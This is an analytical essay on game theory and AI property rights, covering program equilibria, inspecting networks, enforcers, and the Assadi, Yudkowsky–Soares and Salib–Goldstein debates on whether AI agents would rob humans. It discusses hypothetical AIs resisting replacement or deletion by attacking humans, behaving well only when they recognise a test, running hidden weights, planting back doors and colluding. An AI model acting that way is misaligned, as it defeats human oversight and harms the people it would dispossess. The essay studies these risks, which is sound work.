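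Barasz and colleagues consider it a flaw that FairBot also spares a program that always cooperates, since robbing that program would carry no penalty. Their improved version, PrudentBot, spares another program only if it can also prove that the program would seize from one that always seizes. Two PrudentBots leave each other alone but rob any program that would never retaliate. In the data centre, two such tenants would respect each other's machines and take the laboratory's.

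Searching through all these proofs would take far too long. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simpler method. With a small probability, say 5%, the program holds back without simulating the other program. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it, and copies that response. When two such programs simulate each other, each level has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the chain ends after 20 levels on average. A program that always seizes would earn about 1.2 against this program, whereas a copy of this program would earn 3. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that programs of this type also work against opponents that are hard to interpret.

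### Inspecting a trained network

Today's AI agents are mostly trained neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of weights that nobody wrote by hand. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs may be able to inspect each other's minds to check for plans to steal. Assadi replies that networks are opaque even to themselves and resemble brains more than verifiable software. He adds that scanners can read human brains too, so sharing weights may give AIs no advantage. The comparison with brain scanning is weak, and Assadi agreed in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, that the study of networks is ahead of human neuroscience.

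Even if A can't understand B's weights, it could run a copy of B in thousands of invented situations. Assadi finds this idea useful and says he would like to test a possible business partner the same way. But if B can recognise a test, the copy may behave well there and B may still steal in the real building. Duclaux and colleagues note that testing deters cheating only if an agent can't tell the real situation from the tests.

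B might also show A one set of weights and run another. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other observes, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the original game. In the data centre, that means both agents seize. To prevent the switch, A would have to monitor B's hardware while it runs, and B may not want to give a rival that access.

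Partial information can be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, each of which received only a blurred signal about which of the eight it was facing, and varied how cautious the programs were. At a caution of 0.8, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80% sure that it faced a program it would cooperate with under full transparency. Every simulated population then ended in mutual defection when the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty, and in full cooperation when it removed 48%. At a caution of 0.5, the same kind of signal had to remove only 14%, while programs that cooperated only when certain needed full transparency. These thresholds probably don't carry over to the data centre, because a thief there would try to write a program that looked cooperative and wasn't, and nobody in the simulation could add a ninth program of that kind.

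### Language models that write readable programs

An agent could get around its own opacity by handing a particular decision to a short program that others can read. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs might go further and redesign themselves to be legible, because reliable trust would be worth a lot of effort. But a short program binds only what it controls. If it allocates the machines, the agent that wrote it may still be able to break into them another way.

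Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can use programs in this way. They first gave models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Newer models are probably better at this. But the people who wrote the programs weren't trying to fool a reader, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model would spot a program designed to hide that it steals. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses language models as approximate interpreters of each other's code, which is more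 practical than searching for proofs but loses the guarantee.

In another experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other, with the same payoffs as in the data-centre example. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, each copy wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds. A copy could read its opponent's previous program before writing its own, and the programs could read each other while running. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times. They also used a game in which players collect coins on a grid, and taking a coin of the other player's colour hurts that player.

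All three types generally scored highest against the cooperative type, which lost a moderate amount to the other two. The researchers then used the average scores to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperators was stable, and so was a population of deceivers. In the coin game, the pure score-maximisers took over whatever the starting mix of types.

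The programs used each other's code less than the design allowed, examining it most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they settled on variants of tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, an ordinary form of punishment in repeated games. The experiment shows that models can write and read such programs, but it is weak evidence that readable code makes them cooperate. An earlier study that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite found that learning agents that could see each other's workings did not settle on cooperation.

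### Enforcers, deposits and mergers

If A and B can't make themselves readable, they could design a readable AI system together to carry out their agreement. Assadi calls this kind of jointly built enforcer a treaty bot and finds it the most intriguing of the proposed coordination technologies. In the data centre, it might control the power supply and cut off whoever breaks the timetable. A and B would then need to understand only the enforcer. But it would have to stay stronger than A even after A's upgrade, and a system that strong could rob them both.

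Assadi also worries that one party could hide a back door in the enforcer during construction, and that a less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect the design properly. In the upgrade example, B gets 500 if the enforcer works, but only 50 if A has hidden a back door and takes everything from the second day on. B could instead fight at once for an expected 490, so it should accept the enforcer only if it puts the chance of a back door below about 2%. The inspection could be less reliable if war were more destructive. If a fight did permanent damage and left only 80 units a day, fighting would be worth 400 and B could tolerate a risk of 22%.

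A simpler device is a deposit in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, which is a record that many computers maintain together so that no one party controls it. Suppose A and B each deposit 3, and the contract destroys the deposit of anyone who steals. Stealing from a peaceful neighbour now earns 5 − 3 = 2, compared with 3 for holding back. Stealing from a neighbour that also steals earns 1 − 3 = −2, compared with 0 for holding back. Holding back is therefore best whatever the other agent does. But the contract can act only on what reaches its record, so somebody has to report thefts honestly. It also can't take more than the deposit, so an agent that could win the whole building for good would accept the loss of 3.

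A and B could also stop being separate agents, through the joint successor or fused mind that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. One way to combine goals is to have the successor maximise

w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B,

where U_A and U_B measure how well an outcome serves each agent's goals, and w is the weight on A's goals, between 0 and 1. Neither side would spend anything on guarding against the other. Each would probably insist on a weight that reflected its chances in a fight.

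The share of resources each agent's goals receive depends on how much they benefit from additional resources, as well as on the weight. Suppose each goal benefits in proportion to the resources devoted to it, and a unit is worth the same to both. A successor with w = 0.6 would then spend everything on A's goals, because each unit counts for 0.6 there and only 0.4 on B's. If returns diminish and each U is the logarithm of the resources, the successor gives A's goals exactly 60%. The two agents therefore have to agree on how to measure their goals, and each has a reason to misreport its own.

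In the AXRP interview, Assadi said that merging seemed stupid to him. He said that one can average the weights of two networks of the same size, but doubted that anybody uses this in a product. This objection to averaging weights doesn't apply to training a new system on agreed goals. A new system could contain hidden flaws, just as an enforcer could, and the consequences would be more serious because the original agents would no longer be there to correct it.

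### Copies of one model

Copies of the same model might cooperate without any of these devices. Barasz and colleagues quote an old argument for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma: if the other player reasons exactly as you do, it will choose whatever you choose, so the only possible payoffs are 3 each or 1 each. Decision theorists dispute this, partly because your choice doesn't cause the other player's. The argument is more plausible for copies of a program than for people, since networks with the same weights and input normally behave the same way.

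But A and B work for different firms, so even if they were copies, they would have different instructions and memories. They might also face different opportunities, for example if only A discovers a weakness in the building's security. A would then no longer be in the same situation as B, so the argument would give B little protection.

### What the other side doesn't know

Even agents that could bind themselves perfectly might still fight. Assadi points out that, in bargaining theory, fully rational parties can fail to agree either because they cannot commit or because they have private information. Fearon made this argument about wars between states in 1995.

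Suppose A and B contest 100 units and a fight would destroy 20. B knows whether it is strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 20% chance. A considers the two equally likely. A strong B expects 64 from fighting and a weak B expects 16. If A offers 64, B always accepts and A keeps 36. If A offers 16, a weak B accepts and A keeps 84, while a strong B fights and leaves A with an expected 16. The low offer gives A an average of 50, which is more than 36, so A makes it. Half the time B is strong and they fight, which leaves both worse off than a settlement could have.

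If B is strong, it could prove this by letting A inspect its weights, but that might also show A how to beat it. The two agents could perhaps jointly build a system that tests them both and reports only their odds of winning, if both trusted it.

Assadi concludes that AIs will probably coordinate better than people but will still have coordination problems. That seems right for networks like today's. The theorems show that firm commitments are possible between programs that can read each other, but Duclaux and colleagues say that much work remains to get from such toy programs to large neural networks.

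### Where this leaves humans

Better commitments between agents could weaken one protection humans might have. Without such commitments, an agent that steals from the laboratory gives other agents some reason to fear it. But if agent B can read agent A's program and confirm that A takes from the laboratory but never from B, B learns nothing new from the theft. Assadi makes his own case conditional on this point, arguing that the reasons for respecting property still apply if AIs predict each other's actions from past behaviour.

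Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans could not take part in these deals. If an AI offered to join humans in overseeing the creation of a new AI that both sides could trust, they say, humans would lack the skill to propose a trustworthy design or to recognise a proposal that would cheat them. In the enforcer example, a human party might never get its estimate of the chance of a hidden back door below 2%, or might do so by mistake.

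For simple agreements this is probably too pessimistic. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that regulators can audit submitted code and that software can sometimes verify it formally, so people could check a short contract even if they couldn't understand the agent that wrote it. Assadi suggests that AIs could predict humans by training a model on human data. He accepts that simulating an AI may be much easier, but thinks this wouldn't justify excluding humans when so much capital is at stake. Being readable or predictable would make the laboratory's promises credible, but the laboratory would still have no way to punish a thief, so PrudentBot would rob it.

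Humans could instead use trusted AI systems as their representatives. Tennenholtz already had software proxies in mind, such as the programs that bid for people in eBay auctions. The laboratory's representative would inspect other agents' designs, submit programs and help build enforcers. Humans would have to judge whether it was loyal, which brings back the problem of judging an AI that they don't fully understand.

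This is still easier than judging a rival's proposal. Humans could choose the design themselves, start with systems weak enough to test thoroughly, and take their time. They could also have several representatives check each other, but the representatives might collude. In the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, programs generally cooperated more when they knew more about each other.

A loyal and skilful representative would also need bargaining power. Tennenholtz's theorem guarantees a party only what it can secure by itself, which for the laboratory is nothing, however well its representative reads code. The representative would have to control something that the other agents need or fear losing, such as the building's power supply. Humans would then depend more on the loyalty of a powerful AI than on any property rule.

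## The dispute over whether humans would be protected

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume described parties in the laboratory's position. He imagined creatures who live among us and can reason, but are too weak to make us feel their resentment, whatever we did to them. He thought we would be obliged to treat them gently out of humanity, but would not be bound by justice, and that they could own nothing against our will: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." In Hume's view, people keep rules of property because the rules are useful, and restraint toward creatures who cannot retaliate would be useless.

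The economist James Buchanan asked in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) how people of unequal strength would make peace if they began with no rules. He remarked that their agreement might resemble a slave contract, in which the weak work for the strong and in return keep a little more than they could by fighting. This is close to the tribute that the folk theorem allows. Unlike Buchanan's weak parties, however, humans who live on income from land and shares in an economy where AIs do all the work would have no labour to offer, which puts them closer to Hume's creatures.

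Hume also mentioned women as a weaker group that had done better. He wrote that men acting together had enough force to deny women all property, and in many nations did so, yet women were commonly able to "break the confederacy" and share in the rights of society. His explanation, that women succeeded through their charms, is dated, but the example suggests that a weak party may be safe among strong ones that don't act together. Modern writers who expect humans to keep their property mostly rely on a similar argument, based on what AIs have to fear from one another.

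### A country to retire in

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson advised caring more about robots' law than about their values, based on a comparison with retirement. Someone choosing a country to retire in has few skills to sell there, he wrote, and so mostly needs the inhabitants to respect property. He argued that if robots used the same law among themselves as with humans, human savings should buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a much richer world.

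This claim is conditional, and Hanson later suggested how to meet the condition. *Chalmers Reply #2* repeats advice he first gave in April 2010, which was to make the distinction between "them" and "us" less prominent than other distinctions and to have both groups keep the peace through the same institutions. He also proposes retirement and bequest contracts, through which an older generation saves for its later years and pays younger generations to preserve old loyalties. If courts enforced such contracts broadly and for a long time, he argues, our descendants would hesitate to break them because other contracts might then break down too.

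Hanson was replying to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had described an ideal in which we could prove that AI systems, and every system they build, will have benign values. Hanson considers contracts a far easier and safer route, though he accepts that they won't work in every scenario. His comparison has a weakness, however, because a retiree can pick a country with a good record and leave if its government changes, while humanity could do neither. Even a law-abiding country can also treat foreigners' property differently from its citizens'.

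### Why agents might spare what they could take

Assadi gives a fuller account of why agents would fear such an unravelling. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Each agent's wealth depends on a general expectation that nobody will take it, and on others continuing to work and invest because they share that expectation.
2. If agents took everything humans own, this expectation would weaken. Each agent would have some reason to fear that it might be next, and there would be less to buy.
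3. For most agents, that loss would outweigh their share of the takings.
4. Agents will therefore leave human property alone, even if they could take it easily and want nothing else from humans.

None of these premises requires agents to like humans, fear them or want their labour. Assadi thinks the argument applies even to an AI that wanted only paperclips. It might prefer to own the world and turn it into paperclips, but if it couldn't win a revolution alone, it could do better by working, investing and buying paperclips with the proceeds.

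He also denies that respect for property is a uniquely human value that AIs would lack. He points out that hunter-gatherers expect a successful hunter to share his kill, and may ridicule, shun or eventually murder one who refuses. If people came to tolerate large private fortunes because large economies work better that way, AIs might tolerate them for the same reason.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose wealth he puts at about a trillion dollars, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would win any war that followed. He accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. His example of a government that did seize property on a large scale is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without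 compensation and requisitioned crops. He told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and the population of Moscow and St Petersburg by almost 60%.

The Russian figures support the first premise better than the second. Russia was also in a civil war, so the seizures can't account for the whole collapse. More importantly, the Bolsheviks took factories and crops from people whose work the economy needed, whereas the economy would no longer need the work of the idle humans that agents might rob. Filan made this objection to Assadi's argument in general. He said that property rights are useful because they let productive parties coordinate and give them a reason to invest, and that neither benefit seems to require humans who produce nothing to own anything.

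### Other lines the agents could draw

Assadi regards secure property as a focal point, and accepts that agents would abandon the existing system if they had a better focal point. He considers three alternatives: property rights only for a single dominant AI, only for AIs that are exceptionally good at coordinating, or only for AIs in general.

Assadi's argument would not apply to a dominant AI, which he thinks is unlikely to emerge. When Filan asked how likely human extinction or enslavement would be if AIs had property rights, Assadi guessed 5–10%, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. He attributed much of this risk to a single AI, or a well-coordinated society of AIs, very quickly outgrowing the rest of the economy.

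The possibility that AIs might exclude humans for not coordinating well enough is harder to dismiss, because people already exclude creatures that can't coordinate with them. Assadi responds with the writer Katja Grace's argument that we don't trade with ants mainly because we can't talk to them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes if we could explain the job and the pay. AIs can talk to humans, so this barrier wouldn't apply.

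Filan suspected that AIs might develop an ability as far beyond language as language is beyond animal signals, which would put humans in the position of the ants. Assadi replied that a man who sells ice cream on the beach might not understand Amazon's corporate structure even after ten years of lessons, yet Amazon doesn't take his stall. In Assadi's view, a party gets whatever level of property rights it can understand, provided it and the stronger party began in the same legal system.

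But Amazon and the ice cream seller live under a state that can overpower both of them. If Amazon's guards seized the stall, the police would come, whatever other companies thought about the precedent. The example shows that property can be secure despite a gap in sophistication when a third party enforces the rules. The dispute is over whether it would also be secure if the more sophisticated parties ran the system themselves.

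That leaves a division between all AIs and all humans. Assadi argues that most natural divisions of the world don't lead to war, and that most wars don't aim at extermination. He attributes the exceptions to irrational ideology or to threats that one side felt it had to carry out to stay credible. He sees no reason for coalitions to divide this way rather than into mixed groups of humans and AIs. The AIs of early 2026 also didn't seem culturally alien to him. But he thinks denying AIs all rights would make the division much more prominent by giving every AI the same grievance, as slavery did for people. This is one reason he proposes letting AIs own property.

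His argument against all three lines depends on a slow transition. AIs are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so he expects a period in which both work in the same organisations and AIs acquire assets under human law. By the time human labour is worthless, AIs will be "stuck with" that legal system. This seems plausible as an account of where agents' rules would come from, but less persuasive as a guarantee that humans would be protected, because agents that inherit a legal system can still amend it, just as the 49 states could.

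### Idle humans and future idle agents

In the interview, Assadi answered the objection about idle owners by imagining a world where humans are the least capable group, followed by A, B and C agents in rising order of ability. Humans no longer produce anything, but the agents do. If the agents took the humans' property, Assadi argued, the A agents would have reason to worry, because they would then be the least capable group.

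Filan asked why the agents should protect humans when they could protect only those who do something useful, a group that would include the A agents. Assadi replied that the A agents would be safe only for a while. Newer models will one day make them obsolete too, and they will then be idle owners living on savings, "in exactly the same position as the humans". Agents that expect to be idle later therefore have a selfish reason to oppose a rule that lets others take property from the idle, and so to protect people who will never repay them.

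For this to work, agents must expect to become obsolete while still owning something. Filan thought it plausible that AI would keep improving after humans had fallen behind, but he could also imagine a final generation that nothing could surpass. Assadi replied that changing fashions and new ways of running companies might displace even an optimally efficient agent, though he admitted this was speculative.

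An agent might also avoid obsolescence by upgrading itself. Assadi asked why humans couldn't upgrade as well. Filan thought upgrading AIs would probably be easier because people or other AIs can design them for it, while human brains did not evolve to accept new parts. If he is right, the agents with the most to lose could expect to stay useful indefinitely and would have little sympathy for idle owners.

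Assadi gave another reason why even agents that never expect to fall behind might not rob humans. If, for example, they make up 60% of the workforce and rob humans, the weaker agents who make up the other 40% may fear for their own savings and refuse to work for the same wages. Filan pointed out that the strong agents could then destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the freed computers, an option human conquerors don't have. Assadi replied that computers are easier to wreck than land, so agents facing seizure could wreck their own computers first. The economy might also always need small, cheap models for repetitive work, in which case the strong agents would have to rebuild what they had destroyed. Assadi and Filan agreed that it is an open question how hard it will be to protect computers from sabotage.

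Filan's most awkward example was pigs. If fear of setting a bad precedent restrains the strong, people who expect more powerful AIs to arrive should treat pigs well so that AIs will treat people well, but they eat pigs. Assadi answered that pigs don't observe any rule against killing pigs, and that most people have never thought about future AIs, whereas AIs will certainly think about their successors. Filan guessed that vegetarians are a minority even among people who work on AI risk, who do think about future AIs.

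The precedent set by robbing humans may also be less obvious beforehand than afterwards. Assadi cites Martin Niemöller, the German pastor whose poem begins with the victims for whom he did not speak out. Niemöller at first supported Hitler and turned against the regime only when it began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. He eventually learned the right lesson, but it would help humans only if agents learned it before the first expropriation.

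Filan also worried that if one AI expropriated humans, the others would have less reason to hold back. He supposed that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of doing so, perhaps by misjudging its interests. With 20 independent agents, the chance that at least one does is about 10%, and with 200 it is about 63%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another. That would be community enforcement on behalf of humans, and the agents would have to bear the burden of it.

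### The hen and the city of mice

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept, for the sake of argument, that there will be many AIs that keep rules among themselves, but they argue that those rules would not protect humans.

1. Agents that can hurt one another have reason to agree to leave each other's things alone.
2. Humans would not be much of a threat, so the agreement would work without recognising human titles.
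3. An agent that robs humans doesn't show other agents that it would rob them.
4. The agents would all much prefer sharing out human property to pretending that humans own most of the Earth.
5. They will therefore keep their rules with one another and take what humans own.

The third premise directly contradicts Assadi's second. Yudkowsky and Soares support it with the example of a farmer who takes eggs from a hen in his barn. Nobody who saw him would conclude that he was a thief and refuse to do business with him. The point would be stronger if AIs could inspect one another.

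The farmer's neighbours don't mind him taking eggs from his hens, partly because no hen has ever owned anything under the law that protects their own barns. If he took eggs from a bedridden neighbour's shed, the neighbour couldn't stop him any more than the hens could. But the village would think him a thief, because everyone else holds their sheds by the same kind of title. At present, human property is like the neighbour's shed, since humans hold deeds, shares and accounts in the registers that agents would also use. Agents could still come to see humans as hens, but they would have to draw a distinction that the registers don't contain.

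Yudkowsky and Soares give a second example, which doesn't depend on how onlookers judge the theft. They imagine a city founded on the rule that mice own most of the property and make the major decisions, perhaps by running over a board with options written on it. Human residents must obey. They predict that humans would soon hold nearly all the power, although nobody could say when the revolution would happen or what government would follow. They think human ownership of a world full of superhuman AIs would be unstable too, because ownership would be so far out of line with power.

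One reply is that humans, unlike mice, can read a deed, hire a lawyer and know when someone has robbed them. This weakens the comparison but doesn't remove the difficulty. The human residents could still write a new charter that cancels only the deeds held by mice. They could do so without fearing for their own houses, because humans are easy to tell apart from mice.

*The Problem*, a 2025 essay by Rob Bensinger with Mitchell Howe and colleagues for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, makes a related argument about trade. Economists have shown that even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. But the essay argues that this stops protecting the weaker party once the stronger has more to gain by overpowering it. After the car arrived, people stopped trading with horses and turned surplus ones into glue. This is evidence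 against the view that human labour will keep humans safe. It doesn't apply to Assadi's argument in the same way, because he already assumes that human labour is worthless, and humans, unlike horses, own property.

*The Problem* also gives a reason for an AI to attack humans that is unrelated to their wealth, which is that they might build a rival AI with different goals. Filan thought this was the most likely reason an early AI would want to kill us. Assadi replied that property rights would change the AI's incentives. That might be true for an AI that could live alongside the rival under the same rules. But an AI that expected the rival to become dominant would want to stop humans from building it, and respecting their property wouldn't help it do that.

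### Whether AIs against humans is a natural division

Readers of the MIRI essay have argued about whom the agents' property rules would protect. Some expect a property system to become as inclusive as possible, as Bitcoin did, because a system with more members is more useful to each of them. They therefore expect a system that admitted everyone to spread faster than one that excluded humans. They also doubt that coalitions follow obvious differences. Germans fought the English, who were very like them, and each side sought allies among peoples much less like themselves.

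The comparison with Bitcoin works best for members who contribute something, as a new user of a currency does by adding another person to trade with. Idle humans would add some customers, but they would also have claims to land, shares and machines that the other members would otherwise divide among themselves. Garfinkel and Skaperdas's work on groups also suggests that an order may stop growing before it includes everyone.

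Those who doubt that humans would be protected point out that a group can rob outsiders while keeping strict property rules among its own members, as slaveholding societies did. To do this, the group needs enough force and a marker that lets members identify whom they may rob without setting them against each other. Being human looks like a very good marker because it is hard to fake, software updates don't change it, and it would never make an AI a target.

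The first group responds with the example of lawyers, who write the contracts on which everyone else's property depends and could in principle conspire to leave their clients with nothing. In practice they charge high fees and restrict entry to the profession, which is safer and takes much less coordination. The obvious objection is that lawyers would be more dangerous if they outnumbered everyone else and had the stronger army. Still, the example suggests an outcome between full protection and total loss, in which agents regularly take a share of human wealth. Assadi's argument is weakest against this outcome. He told Filan that partial expropriation has sometimes been economically rational, and a moderate levy on idle owners might not frighten anyone else.

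The two sides also disagree about people who don't work. Today's law protects pensioners, severely disabled people and heirs who have never had a job, and many of them couldn't defend themselves. But people expect to grow old, and most pensioners have relatives who care about them. Agents would have no human relatives and will never grow old as humans do. Assadi uses obsolescence to argue that agents would have a similar expectation, but the argument succeeds only if agents see human retirement as like their own.

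### What agents would gain and what they would risk

The larger the share of wealth humans own, the more agents would gain by taking it. Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth and agents own the rest. If the agents take everything humans own and divide it in proportion to what each agent already has, every agent's holdings rise by h/(1 − h). In two hypothetical cases, the gain is 11% if humans own 10% of all wealth and 100% if they own 50%.

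An agent has to set two losses against this. Let p be the extra chance, caused by the taking, that others will later strip the agent of its own holdings. Let g be the fraction by which the holdings lose value because the economy grows more slowly. Leaving aside the cost of the seizure itself, taking pays only if

h/(1 − h) > p + g.

If g is 5% and humans own 10% of everything, taking their property is profitable as long as p is below about 6%. If humans own half, it is profitable as long as p is below 95%. The formula somewhat overstates the gain, because an agent that is later robbed also loses what it took. With that loss included and growth unaffected, taking is profitable only if p is less than h. So if humans own half of everything, an agent should refrain if it thinks taking their property would give it at least a 50% chance of being robbed next.

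Slower growth could matter as much as fear of robbery. Suppose an agent discounts future income at 10% a year and its income grows by 5% a year, so its holdings are worth 20 times its annual income. If growth fell to 4%, they would be worth 16.7 times its income, a loss of about 17%, which is more than the 11% gain from taking a tenth of the world's wealth. But if humans are idle, robbing them slows the economy mainly by frightening agents that still work and invest, so the growth rate g depends on much the same fear as p.

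The formula also explains why the two sides' favourite examples support opposite conclusions. Alaska holds less than a hundredth of American wealth, so the other states would gain less than 1% by seizing all of it, and even a slight fear of being next should stop them. In the city of mice, the victims own most of the property. If they own 90%, seizing it would multiply the humans' holdings by ten, and only a very strong fear of being next would stop them. Assadi told Filan that he expects AIs to own most property eventually, because they will earn more and invest what they earn. If that happens peacefully, the temptation to seize human property shrinks each year, and the most dangerous time is when agents are already strong enough to take it and humans still own most property.

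Suppose humans own 10% of wealth, A agents 30% and the stronger C agents 60%. If the agents together seize the humans' share, the A agents end up with 33% and the C agents with 67%. This would increase the C agents' wealth by 11%, but robbing the A agents next would increase it by another 50%. The A agents should find that alarming, particularly if they expect to become idle.

But the C agents already had a lot to gain from attacking the A agents before anyone robbed a human. Protecting humans helps the A agents only if it makes such an attack less likely, and that depends on which rule the agents think they are following. If the rule is that nobody takes registered property, seizing human property breaks it and makes the A agents' own titles worth less. But if the rule only forbids taking property from an AI, the A agents can collect their 11% without breaking it and at no extra risk.

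The A agents may not know whether the others apply one rule to all property or treat AI property separately. Suppose the seizure would carry a 60% chance of losing everything under a common rule, and no extra risk if AI property is treated separately. If humans own 10% of wealth and growth is unaffected, the A agents should join in only if they are at least 83% sure that the others will treat AI property separately. If humans owned half of all wealth, 17% would be enough.

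Assadi can therefore agree with Yudkowsky and Soares on the logic and still reach the opposite conclusion, because they disagree about how sharp that line would be. Assadi's gradual transition would blur it by producing many grades of agent, as well as firms that humans and AIs own together. An agent that wanted to seize only human wealth would then have to trace who ultimately owned each share. Emulated human minds, if anyone builds them, would blur the line further. Hanson's proposal to use the same institutions for humans and AIs is a way to blur it on purpose.

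The division between AIs and humans would be sharper if agents could reliably inspect one another, or if laws put all AIs in one class and all humans in another. If most agents were copies of a few models with shared goals, the division might instead run between families of models. Each family could then rob weaker families as well as humans, and a property rule that covered every AI would be as fragile as one that covered humans.

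## Formal models of humans facing stronger agents

Assadi argues that agents spare humans because they fear what other agents would do. Other writers have modelled the direct relation between humans and a stronger AI, mostly treating humanity as one player and AI as another. Such models can't show whether AIs would keep property rules among themselves, but they do show what a stronger party would have to want or fear from humans before it left them anything.

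### Why attack is the default under present law

Salib and Goldstein limit their model to moderately powerful AIs, which might defeat humanity but would take a real risk by trying. These AIs have goals that partly conflict with human goals, and they can anticipate what humans will do.

Under present law, such an AI belongs to the company that made it. If it shares 40% of the company's goals, the company gains by replacing it with one that shares 80%, and the police and courts will back the company if the AI resists. But replacement would end the AI's pursuit of its own goals, so it has a strong reason to resist. Neither side can safely launch a limited attack, because the other would recover and retaliate. In this model, an attack is therefore an attempt to disempower the other side permanently. Attacks by humans include switching the AI off, retraining it or bringing it under total control.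 Each side can instead ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI gets 1,000, humans get 1,000 | AI gets 5,000, humans get 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI gets 0, humans get 5,000 | AI gets 3,000, humans get 3,000 |

These are the payoffs of the data-centre game multiplied by a thousand, so each side again does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, and both attack. Unlike in the data-centre game, a successful attack leaves nobody to retaliate the next day.

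Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order follows from four assumptions: the winner gains the loser's resources, fighting destroys some of them, a war in which both sides attack destroys more, and striking is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit the situation, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

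Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects deletion and has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted might help a little, even if humans may still make the AI work for them. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that obeys under this arrangement gets a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from war, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

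This peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack won 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would work, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to keep to the arrangement. Humans also lose whatever the AI gains, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will honour the right for long.

### How contracts change the game

Salib and Goldstein identify ordinary trade as an arrangement that makes both sides richer. In their example, a buyer could pay 3 for goods worth 1 to the seller and 6 to the buyer. Without courts, whoever performs first risks getting nothing in return. Courts make cheating unprofitable by letting the cheated party sue. The table gives one party's payoff in each case.

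| | Both perform | Only this party cheats | Only the other party cheats | Both cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without courts** | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| **With courts** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Humans and AIs couldn't use a contract to rule out war, since a successful attacker would leave no court to hear the case. But a court can enforce a deal that exchanges, say, a vaccine formula for computing time. An AI could rely on such deals if it had the rights Salib and Goldstein propose, which are to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. An attacker would then lose all later deals. Each round of trade gives each side a payoff of 3, while a surprise attack gives the attacker 5,000, so trade has yielded more after 1,667 rounds. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides do better to keep trading.

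This calculation overstates how much trade deters an attack. In Salib and Goldstein's version, an attack sets the attacker's total at 5,000 whatever it has already earned, so an AI that attacks after 2,000 rounds forfeits 6,000 of past profit. A real attacker would keep that profit, so only the loss of future trade could deter it. Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just raise the number of rounds needed. But endless trade is worth 3/(1 − d), where d is the discount factor for one round. This reaches 5,000 only when d is at least 0.9994, so no number of rounds is enough to deter a less patient AI.

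This condition is easier to meet when more rounds of trade fit into a year. With one round a day, an AI that values next year at 80% of this year would have just enough reason not to attack. With one round a week, it would have to value next year at 97%. Salib and Goldstein imagine billions of deals, which would make the condition easy to meet. Their conclusion therefore holds if an AI's yearly gains from trade with humans are a substantial fraction of what it could win by attacking.

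They cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. A randomised experiment gave some Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks, which made them more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general mechanism, but in each case the two sides had similar abilities and neither could do all the other's work.

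Even very profitable trade doesn't guarantee peace, because an AI that expects an attack still does better to attack. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, the AI should trade only if it thinks humans are at least 50% likely to trade too. That threshold rises to 91% if trade is worth 5,100 and falls to 17% if it is worth 10,000. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if both turn up. Salib and Goldstein value legal rights partly as a signal in this game. By granting rights to AIs still too weak to demand them, humans would give up work they could have taken for free, which makes their intention to trade more believable.

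This is also their answer to the idea that humans and AIs would reach the same arrangement without any change in the law. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that neighbours in close-knit communities settle disputes mostly by informal norms, but Salib and Goldstein think such norms would be too weak for a vast economy of strangers. The record-keeper that Milgrom and colleagues described might do some of a court's work there, but it could not stop the police from helping an owner delete an AI that had just signed a contract.

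### Whether humans would have anything to sell

Humans could begin by selling AIs resources that AIs can put to better use. Once AIs had bought what they wanted, however, peace would depend on the value of human labour. Salib and Goldstein say their scheme fails if that labour becomes worthless. Assadi differs from them in assuming that it will.

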